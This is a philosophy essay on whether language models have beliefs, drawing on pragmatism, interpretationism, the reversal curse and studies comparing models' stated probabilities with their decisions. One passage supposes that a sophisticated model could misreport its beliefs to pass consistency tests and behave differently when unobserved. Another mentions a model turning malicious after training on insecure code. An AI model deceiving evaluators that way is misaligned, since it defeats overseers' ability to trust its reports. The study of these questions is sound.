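Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, contrasts pragmatism, the view that belief has to show in conduct, with intellectualism, the view that sincerely judging something to be so is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as professors. Yet Daniel is forced and condescending with the man who clears the tables, and he steps aside in hallways for people who look rich. He hardly notices when a well-dressed customer interrupts a shabbily dressed one, but he finds it rude when the shabbily dressed customer interrupts.

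An intellectualist says that Daniel believes in equal respect but doesn't live up to it, while Schwitzgebel says that Daniel is in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel grants that the facts about Daniel fit either description, so he argues that we should choose the more useful one. He prefers his own because how people generally act and react matters more to us than what they endorse, and because a demanding notion of belief gives people like Daniel a reason to look at their own behaviour.

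This argument carries over to machines fairly easily. A coding assistant might explain clearly, when asked, why programs should never store passwords as plain text, and then write a program that stores them that way. Its users have more reason to care about the program than about the explanation. Intellectualists also face a difficulty with machines, since their account requires a sincere judgement and it isn't clear what would make a model's answer sincere.

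For Peirce, belief is a habit, but Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman contrast the two. They say that people like Daniel believe what they profess, and they attribute the rest to habit or association rather than belief. Pragmatists don't have to accept that verdict on Daniel, but they do need their own way of telling beliefs from mere habits.

### When a habit is less than a belief

Gilbert Ryle, who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949), sorted dispositions by how many ways they can show themselves. A single-track disposition always shows itself the same way, as when salt dissolves in water or a smoker reaches for a cigarette. A many-track disposition has no fixed list of manifestations. Engel repeats Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice on a lake is thin. He keeps off it and warns the children, but if he wants his worst enemy dead, he may advise that enemy to walk across. These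 actions have little in common except that they all make sense if the ice is thin.

A disposition can have more or fewer tracks, and one can check for them without any view about what lies inside. Stephen Stich, by contrast, focused on internal states. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), he argued that people have many states that carry information and help produce their beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He called these states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief".

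English speakers, for example, follow grammatical rules that they cannot state. Suppose a speaker's language system contains a certain rule, and she also believes that if English has this rule, then Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with her beliefs. If a linguist persuades her that English has the rule, she will draw the conclusion at once. Stich thought that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are open to consciousness and available for inference in general. Researchers can at least test whether a machine's states are available for inference in this way.

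Gendler's aliefs, which she introduced in 2008, are another kind of state that falls short of belief. A tourist who steps onto a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon believes it is safe, but her knees shake and she wants to get off. Gendler says the tourist has an alief, an automatic bundle of a representation of the drop, a feeling of fear and an urge to retreat. An alief comes from habit or instinct and does not go away when the evidence changes, so the tourist can still tremble after reading the engineers' report.

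A language model could show a similar split. Suppose a user changes one detail of a famous riddle so that the answer is now obvious, and the model still gives the famous answer. When asked to repeat the riddle, it gets the changed detail right. The familiar wording has then triggered a habit that the changed detail did not stop. Peirce would hardly have called that habit a belief, since it isn't sensitive to whether the answer is true.

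### Two levers

Psychologists can test whether an animal's action depends on some grasp of its results or is just a habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, until those rats no longer wanted them. Back at the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. The experimenters gave out no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine what they had already learned about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets.

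This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Adams reported a year later that after much longer training, making the pellets unattractive no longer reduced the pressing, which had become a habit.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, has a precise version of this difference. A model-free program stores, or caches, one number for each action, and after every reward r it moves that number a little towards what it received:

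new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Here Q is the cached value of the action and α is a small step size. A model-based program learns what each action leads to and, separately, how much each outcome is worth. When it has to choose, it calculates:

value of action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its present worth)

Suppose the left lever always gives food, worth 10, and the right lever always gives water, worth 4. After enough practice, both programs press left. Now the food becomes worthless, and the programs learn this away from the levers. The caching program still has 10 stored for left and 4 for right, so it presses left. The planning program looks up what left produces, finds food, which it now values at 0, and presses right because water is still worth 4.

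If the caching program keeps receiving worthless food, it eventually learns. With α at 0.1, its value for the left lever drops by a tenth with every press. After nine presses the value is about 3.9, and the program switches levers. It has to unlearn an old habit gradually, while the planner needs only the information about the food.

Something in the planner functions as a belief that the left lever gives food. It is separate from any desire, and it would lead to different actions if the desires changed. The caching program has no such component. Its stored value of 10 combines what the lever produces with how good that is, and it would be the same if the lever produced music worth 10. Ramsey's chicken might be like the caching program. If bad experiences have done nothing more than give a low value to pecking at that sort of caterpillar, the chicken still satisfies Ramsey's condition, since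 its avoidance is useful exactly when the caterpillar is poisonous. Yet it would go on avoiding the caterpillars even if it had found out elsewhere that their poison no longer hurt it.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan argued in 2005 that brains use both planning and cached values, and that whichever gives the more certain estimate at the moment controls behaviour. Planning makes good use of limited experience, but long calculations are demanding and introduce errors. Cached values need a great deal of experience to become reliable, but are then quick to use and take little computation. This would explain why Adams's rats became insensitive only after long training.

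A program can pass the devaluation test without fully grasping the situation. It could store which outcome each lever eventually leads to, and weight each lever by what its outcome is worth now. Like the planner, it would turn away from food that had become worthless. But if the left lever opened a door to a corridor, and someone showed the program that the corridor now led to water instead of food, it would still expect food from the left lever, because it had never stored the steps in between.

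Much of a language model's later training works by reward, but that doesn't settle whether the trained model relies on cached values. A current chatbot that is told about the two levers and the worthless food will have no trouble choosing the right lever, although it has no cached value for either.

A fairer test would train the habit into the weights. An engineer could reward a shopping assistant thousands of times for choosing the fastest courier, then tell it that this customer cares only about cost. If the assistant still chose the fastest courier, even though it could say that another was cheaper, it would be acting like the overtrained rats.

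### The reversal curse

Many experiments have tested a related question, whether a model can use a fact stored in its weights in ways it did not practise during training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up celebrities and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For thirty celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another thirty it always came after. The model saw each fact in thirty wordings.

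When the training sentences put the name first, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time, but the right name for a description 0.0% of the time. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the set. For facts with the description first, the scores were 96.7% in the trained direction and 0.1% in reverse. Bigger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

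The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It correctly answered who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. However, models not trained to withhold such information showed a similar gap.

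But when the prompt contained "A is B", GPT-4 inferred "B is A" without difficulty. So the models could make the inference, but not from a fact they had only in their weights. Similarly, Stich's English speaker can reason from her rule of grammar once somebody tells it to her.

The main cause of the reversal curse seems to be the direction of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that next-token prediction on the sentence "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but not A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already found that the training objective makes a large difference. On one reversal task, GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%, while Meta's Llama scored 0%.

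More text does not solve the problem by itself, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of words. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names left intact, and their performance on reversals improved sharply.

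Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler remedy in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that included "Alice's husband is Bob". The added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they raised a one-billion-parameter model's rate of correct reversals from almost zero to 50%.

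They explain this with a very small network, whose weights can be pictured as a grid with a cell for each pair of question word and answer word. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the value in the cell from Alice to Bob. The question about Bob's wife uses the cell from Bob to Alice, which has the same value as the cell from Bob to any other wife, so the right answer has no advantage. The new sentences raise the values in the cells from each person to themselves. Training tends towards the simplest grid that fits all the examples, which now has a raised value in the cell from Bob to Alice as well. The proof assumes that the network already treats "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the remedy relies on some earlier understanding of how the two relations fit together.

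### Does reasoning remove it?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without letting them reason first. They checked whether a model could reproduce a fact in its original context, then whether it could answer questions about it in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the order of the original text and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two. Because these facts are real, a model may have read many of them in both orders, which could explain why the gap was much smaller than in Berglund's experiments even without reasoning.

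Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model only had to pick the answer from a list. They conclude that models have the link in both directions and just have trouble recalling it. That doesn't quite follow, because a model could pick the right answer using only the forward link. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is on the list, the model can start from Oasis and follow the link to the club.

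A more controlled experiment suggests that reasoning models do something like this. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught new facts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it to reason about them. In one test, they used invented people like Berglund's and gave the model a description of a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. In its written reasoning, the model went through the names it had learned one at a time and recalled the description for each. For example, it recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and ruled him out. It was working from name to description, the direction it had practised.

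This sometimes found the right person, while the same model without reasoning failed even with sixteen attempts. But it worked much less well than putting the facts into the prompt. Reasoning let the model work around the missing link without supplying it, so the model still had to come up with the right name before it could check it, and its checks were often wrong.

People sometimes need a detour too. Many of us have to run through part of the alphabet to say which letter comes before Q, and nobody would conclude that we don't believe it is P. So needing a detour is not enough to show that a model lacks a belief. It is odder that models need one so often, since a person who has just learned who directed a film can usually name either the film or the director when given the other.

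Reasoning helped much more when the model could combine several facts. In another test, Chaudhry and colleagues taught the model invented versions of facts such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", in separate documents, and asked about the consequences. With reasoning, it did about as well on some of these questions as a model that had all the documents in its context. It did the same with a second set of facts that it had not been trained to reason about. By Stich's test of inference, these facts are closer to beliefs than the grammar rule is, because the model can use them with other facts once it has recalled them, or at least written them out.

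### What is useful, and for what

Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, think that neopragmatism best describes what networks learn, because training selects weights only because they help to fit a target function. Neopragmatists, above all Richard Rorty, see thought as a way of coping with the world rather than mirroring it. Bikić and Mukherjee likewise say that a network contains successful patterns, or "habits", and no representations of things. They compare it to pigeons that learned to pick out breast cancer in medical images without any concept of illness.

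Part of this fits the reversal curse. If the name always comes first, a link from the film to its director doesn't help predict the next word, so ordinary training doesn't build one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with models that learn by filling in hidden words. One model got 86.4% of reversals right on the invented celebrities. The score fell to zero when the researchers never hid the names, so that the model never had to predict a name from a description.

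Success didn't seem to come from a single stored fact, either. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the model stored them separately, although these simple tests could have missed a more complicated connection. If the two were stored separately, a model can acquire the wider pattern of behaviour we expect from a believer by learning two narrower habits, which a dispositionalist can accept.

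But usefulness in training does not fully explain a model's habits. Ma's model often went from Bob to Alice, although no example rewarded it for doing so. Explaining habits by their usefulness also does not rule out representations, since representing the world may help a network to predict text.

Bikić and Mukherjee themselves point out that calling something useful leaves open what it is useful for, and Ramsey's condition depends heavily on the answer. In pretraining, a habit is useful if it helps to predict text. If most of the text says bats are blind, a model that continues "bats are" with "blind" will predict well, whether or not bats can see. The condition for its success is that people write that bats are blind, so by Ramsey's rule the model believes, correctly, that people write this. For the habit to amount to a false belief about bats, its success has to depend on bats. Later training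 could create this dependence if raters mark the answer down because bats can see, or if the model has to do a task that goes wrong when it treats bats as blind.

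## Belief as the attribution that best predicts behaviour

A model that continues "bats are" with "blind" may have a false belief about bats or a true one about what people write. An observer can try to tell which by looking at what else the model does. If it also controls the lights in a zoo, and leaves them on all night in the bat house on the grounds that bats can't see them, a belief about bats explains this much better than a belief about what people write. Interpretationists hold that this is enough for the model to have the belief about bats.

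### Reading a whole mind at once

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its circuits or program, but if she assumes that it wants to win and can see that her queen is undefended, she can predict that it will take the queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer.

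He was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. But the attribution is hardly worth making, because the thermostat has only a few such beliefs and the design stance predicts its behaviour just as well.

Donald Davidson came to a similar view by thinking about how we interpret strangers. What people say depends both on what they believe and on what they mean by their words, and an interpreter knows neither at first. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. By Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters should prefer readings on which the speaker is mostly right and consistent. He thought they had to, because we couldn't identify anyone's beliefs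 if we had to treat most of them as false.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) state the view in a form we can apply to machines. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational.

Interpretationism is close to Stalnaker's theory, which also defines belief and desire together. It differs more from Schwitzgebel's, which lets us compare a person with the stereotype for one belief at a time without requiring the results to be consistent. Interpretationists assign all the beliefs and desires at once, and rationality limits which assignments they can consider. Geraldine, who denies at lunch that her son smokes but suspects at night that he does, is an ordinary in-between case for Schwitzgebel. For an interpretationist, the method starts to fail in her case, because no consistent set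 of beliefs predicts both her denial and her suspicion. On this view, a system that was like this about everything would have no beliefs. Evidence that language models contradict themselves is therefore a more serious threat to interpretationism than to a dispositional view.

### Coining a name

Lederman and Kyle Mahowald use interpretationism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). Some researchers think that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. They first defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human texts in which its words were used before.

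Names that a model coins are harder to explain. Suppose a user gives a model some seismic readings, and the model finds a cluster of small tremors that nobody had noticed, calls it "the Harrow swarm" and goes on using the name. The name seems to refer to those tremors, yet no human text ever used it for them. When a person coins a name, it refers to what she meant by it. The same explanation would work for the model if it had intentions, and interpretationists can say that it does if attributing intentions to it explains its behaviour well.

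A defender of bibliotechnism could reply that the model introduced the name with a description, such as "this cluster of tremors", and that the old words in the description determine what the new name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion is conditional in any case. They point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and they don't claim that language models are conscious or intelligent. Researchers have to find out whether belief attributions explain models' behaviour well by using them to try to predict it.

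### One number, sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far. It tests whether a single hidden number for each case can predict how the model would answer many different questions about that case. The paper interprets this number as the model's degree of belief.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

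Each of nine models gave 16 answers about every case. One was a numerical probability, and two more asked for a likelihood on a five-step scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, for example whether to screen the patient. One of these left it to the model when to say yes, while the other 12 gave it a rule in one of three framings:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
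- A missed case is four times as costly as an unnecessary screening.
- A bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

For anyone who simply maximises the expected result, these come to the same thing. If p is the probability of disease, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 has an expected value of

p × r − (1 − p) × 1

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4 the threshold is 20%. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 2, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%. An agent that thinks the disease has a probability of 30% should take the bet at 4 to 1, where it expects to gain half a point, and refuse it at 2 to 1, where it expects to lose a tenth of a point.

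The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder linked it to each yes-or-no decision by the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model says yes. The expression on the left is the log-odds of yes, and z appears on the right in the same form. For each kind of question, α and β determine the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the model switches between them. Suppose the switch comes at z = 0.2. With β = 5, a model says yes 94% of the time when z is 0.3 and 2% of the time when z is 0.1. With β = 1, the figures are 63% and 31%, so the belief still pushes the decision the right way but leaves a lot to chance.

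A flexible enough equation could fit any behaviour. This one is very restrictive, because a higher degree of belief can make a "yes" answer more likely but never less likely. Making the equation more flexible, or giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, brought no detectable improvement.

Smolin and Wilder tested the equation on cases they had not used to fit it. They estimated z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases the prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

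In a harder version, the type of question, the domain, or both were new to the observer. For instance, an observer who had seen a model make bets and apply thresholds to patients and experiments might have to predict how it weighs the downsides of its choices in the game Werewolf. For the most capable models, these predictions remained highly accurate. This is better evidence for belief than the first result, because an ordinary statistical predictor trained on kidney patients would not help predict choices in Werewolf.

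The hidden number was also easy to find in the best models, where one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer guides, and these models often followed the rules differently depending on the framing. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study.

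All the questions included an instruction to reason in writing before answering. A strong model can therefore write down a probability estimate and compare it with the threshold, so the equation partly captures skill at following a rule. The model must also produce similar estimates for the same patient in separate conversations, which that skill doesn't explain. But a printed risk chart would give perfectly consistent estimates too, and nobody thinks the chart has beliefs. An interpretationist can reply, as Dennett did about the thermostat, that the chart does only one thing, which we can predict by reading the chart, without attributing beliefs to it.

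Smolin and Wilder do not claim that interpretationism is correct. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, and they leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of inner state. Their tests cover single yes-or-no judgements that a model makes on the spot about an unfamiliar case. These are rather different from standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

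### Probabilities that don't add up

Earlier studies found much less coherence. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths tested four models with combinations of probabilities that must come to zero. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5, both together 0.4 and at least one of them 0.8. Subtracting the last two from the sum of the first two gives −0.1, whereas consistent probabilities would give zero. Zhu and Griffiths found that models often failed such tests, and in the same directions as people do. When they asked about one event repeatedly, the models' answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do.

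This is a weaker argument against belief because people are similar, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts an exchange in which a listener objects to the word "beliefs" in a talk about language models. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. If the reply is right, interpretationists need a standard of rationality that people can meet, and they can't then raise it for machines.

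Coherence also seems to improve with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities on new evidence more closely in line with Bayes' theorem. In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at accumulating evidence about a hidden cause, but did not reliably use their inferences to predict what would happen next.

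*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting a model to take evidence into account and measured how far each result departed from a Bayesian update. Some methods came close to Bayes' theorem, while others followed a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A model says that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a certain test is positive in 80% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. By Bayes' theorem, a patient who tests positive then has the disease with a probability of

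0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

If the model gives 0.4 when someone asks about such a patient directly, its answers are inconsistent. But the test may really be positive in only 12% of healthy people. The correct answer would then be about 0.43, close to the model's direct answer. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that the probabilities models use in the calculation are wrong. If the direct answer also predicts what the model does, an interpretationist then has more reason to treat that answer, rather than the calculated one, as the model's belief about the patient.

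### Betting against one's own opinion

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether models act on the confidence they report. They took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended, and measured how likely each of seven models thought each event was. Then they showed each model the market's odds, told it to bet in line with its beliefs, and checked whether it bet on the side its own probability favoured. No model did so more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

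The models mostly understood the task, since six of the seven always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin. Treating the odds as new evidence doesn't explain the mismatch between their bets and their reported probabilities either. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and is shown a market probability of 75% might sensibly move to 70%, but at 70% it should still bet against the event. The bets a model made under two different instructions about risk also agreed about 90% of the time, so something steady other than its reported probability was guiding them.

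Two further tests gave milder results. In one, Pal and colleagues offered models a search tool that would give the right answer to a trivia question, and told them to use it only if they were unsure. In the other, they told models that their answer was wrong. Models were generally more likely to search or give in when they were less confident, but often only slightly. Well-calibrated models, whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, were hardly more consistent in their actions than other models.

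Confidence measured by how often a model repeated an answer over several runs fitted its actions much better than confidence it stated as a number, with an average consistency of 0.61 against 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two measures were about equally well calibrated. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly true. Their methods may have missed the belief on which the model acts, or the model may have no fixed belief and may arrive at a different view each time. The first explanation is compatible with interpretationism, but the second would mean that there was no stable belief to attribute.

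Other studies from the same period conflict on whether models act on the confidence they report. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to take on contracts, and found that their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had reported. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering questions under heavy penalties for mistakes, even when their stated confidence was low enough that they should have abstained.

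In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a finer test using medical decisions. They gave four models 200 cases in each of four diagnostic tasks. In one conversation the model reported the probability of the illness, and in another it chose between diagnosing the illness, ruling it out and deferring. If the stated probability is the model's belief, it should reflect all the information about whether the patient is ill that the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability for patients in two groups but diagnoses the illness only in the first, and the first group turns out to be ill more often. The model's decisions then contain information about the illness that is missing from its stated probabilities.

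This happened to some degree in all 16 pairings of a model with a task, but the size of the gap varied a good deal. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. A higher stated probability clearly moved decisions in a consistent direction in nine pairings, while six were borderline and one went the wrong way.

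Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are well behind today's best. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises steeply with capability, so the use of weaker models probably explains a large part of the disagreement. The tasks differ too. To answer a Metaculus question, a model has to weigh up the state of the world without much help, whereas a patient's profile contains the relevant facts. Wilder also worked on both of the studies most favourable to belief, so it would be good for another group to repeat the betting experiment with current models.

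### What bets can reveal about a machine

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that bets could reveal a model's credences, because a model has no use for money. It may turn down a good bet because it assigns the event a low probability, or because winning has no value to it.

Yamin and colleagues found a way around part of this problem. They proved that some patterns of reports and decisions are impossible for any approximately rational agent that believes what it reports, whatever it wants. The gap between report and decision described above is one such pattern. Their method relies on asking the same model the same thing many times in fresh conversations, which researchers can't do with people, so that its report can't influence its decision. They present the method as a way to apply one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, that the system must use the belief.

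Smolin and Wilder dealt with the missing desires differently, by writing the payoffs into the question. The strongest models then behaved much as if they had the desires the question specified. Together, these studies largely answer the practical side of the doubt by showing that researchers can get a usable measure of belief from a model's behaviour. Models' reports are still an incomplete guide. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models decide as if they gave each feature of the options a certain priority, but can only partly say which features influenced them.

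Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Yamin and colleagues write that a model that passes has merely not been caught out, and that a sufficiently sophisticated one could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match. Interpretationists would say that such a model has a real hidden belief if the deception would show in its behaviour in some circumstances, such as when it thinks nobody is watching, and that the tests were then too narrow to find it. On their view, if the deception would not show under any circumstances, there is no hidden belief and so no deception.

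### Different beliefs, same behaviour

More than one set of beliefs and desires may predict the same behaviour. Suppose a model recommends screening a patient for kidney disease. It may put the probability of disease at 40% and regard a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary screening, which gives a threshold for screening of 33%. Or it may put the probability at 8% and regard a missed case as 19 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 5%. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes this point about medical decisions generally, and therefore asks models for their probabilities before trying to infer their preferences.

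More behaviour narrows the choice, but only under further assumptions. Yamin and colleagues had to rule out preferences that depend directly on what the model reads about the patient. Otherwise one could always explain the model's decisions by a preference for screening seventy-year-old men, without any belief about who is ill. Similarly, we can shift or stretch all the values of Smolin and Wilder's hidden number z on the log-odds scale without changing any predicted decision, if we adjust α and β to compensate. We can't tell from the decisions alone whether a patient's z is 0.2 or 0.3, so Smolin and Wilder use the probabilities that the model states to fix the scale.

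Davidson was not worried by this kind of freedom. He compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works well for the scale of z, since any scale will do if we use it consistently. It works less well for the two descriptions of the screening decision, because only one of them makes the model badly overconfident if the true probability is 8%. It hardly works at all for the bats. The belief that bats are blind is false and the belief that people write that they are is true, so these can't be two descriptions of one state of mind. An interpretationist has to hope that further behaviour, such as how the model runs the lights at the zoo, will favour one of them. If nothing the model would ever do favours either, she must accept that it has neither belief in particular.

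### Weights, instance or character

To predict a system's behaviour, one must first decide what counts as the system. Instances that share the same weights can tell different users different stories. David Chalmers distinguished several candidates in 2025, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out and assess:

- **The model**, meaning the function that the weights define. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different ones that no coherent set of beliefs would predict all of it.
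- **The hardware** that runs it. But a data centre may process successive parts of one conversation on machines in different states, and each machine handles many conversations at once.
- **The virtual instance**, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **The thread**, which is the whole conversation even if a different model takes over halfway through. This is the candidate that Chalmers prefers.

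Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more connects them. At every token, a transformer stores intermediate results and reuses them at later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found a state that represented "rabbit" before the line began, and this state influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

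Only the model that computed these stored results can use them. If another model takes over, it has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own, which may well lead to a different rhyme. For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Their argument assumes that inner representations matter, whereas an interpretationist would ask only whether the conversation remained predictable after the switch.

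Role play raises a different difficulty. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot is always playing a character, and that its apparent beliefs are the character's. They gave the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. It says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to several questions, and then says the object was a pencil. If one reruns the last step, it may say a spoon instead, which fits the earlier answers equally well. The model may therefore not have chosen any object when the character claimed to have one in mind. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the same game to study cases in which a model's answers stay consistent while its internal choice of object drifts.

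A player who reads only the transcript would predict the answers fairly well by supposing that the chatbot is thinking of a pencil. This attribution is wrong, because it implies that the chatbot would say "pencil" in every rerun, and the chatbot sometimes names something else. Interpretationists should therefore count what a system would do in reruns as part of the behaviour they have to predict. Models that keep private notes can write their choice down first, and then the attribution may be correct.

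A character's beliefs can also differ from the beliefs that best predict the behaviour of the system playing it. If a model plays a medieval monk, the monk's beliefs predict most of its lines, but not that it will drop the part and recommend an ambulance when the user mentions chest pains. To predict that, we need to attribute modern medical beliefs to something other than the monk, and we need a reason for doing so.

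The obvious candidate is the helpful assistant that developers train the model to be. Beckmann and Butlin think this character is much more stable than the ones Shanahan described. They cite a study that had three models play 275 characters and recorded their activations. In one model, four directions of variation accounted for 70% of the differences between characters. In all three, the main direction ran from roles like the ordinary assistant's to fantastical roles such as a ghost. In another experiment, engineers trained a model on insecure computer code, and it gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects as well, as if it had switched to a different character with its own opinions. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the believer could be a character within one conversation or a character across all of a model's conversations, and that neither can easily be dismissed in favour of the virtual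 instance.

For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, for example about how likely it was that a player called Jamie was a werewolf, without asking it for a number. They then continued each piece five times and asked for the probability. About half of the variation among the 25 answers for each case was due to which piece of reasoning the model started from. In a second version of the experiment, they tried to predict a model's decisions from its probability reports, and its reports from its decisions. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the report and the decision followed the same piece of reasoning, but they were still better than chance when the two followed different pieces.

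So two instances of one model that have read the same transcript tend to agree about Jamie, but thinking it over can lead them to disagree. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found something similar when it tested whether models follow the rules of probability. Models often broke the rules across separate conversations, but the stronger ones mostly followed them within a single conversation. An observer who wants to predict whether the model will vote against Jamie should therefore attribute the belief to the instance. If the question were about the capital of France, every instance would presumably give the same answer, so attributing the belief to the instance rather than to their shared weights would make little difference to the prediction.

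## Explicit, derived and tacit belief

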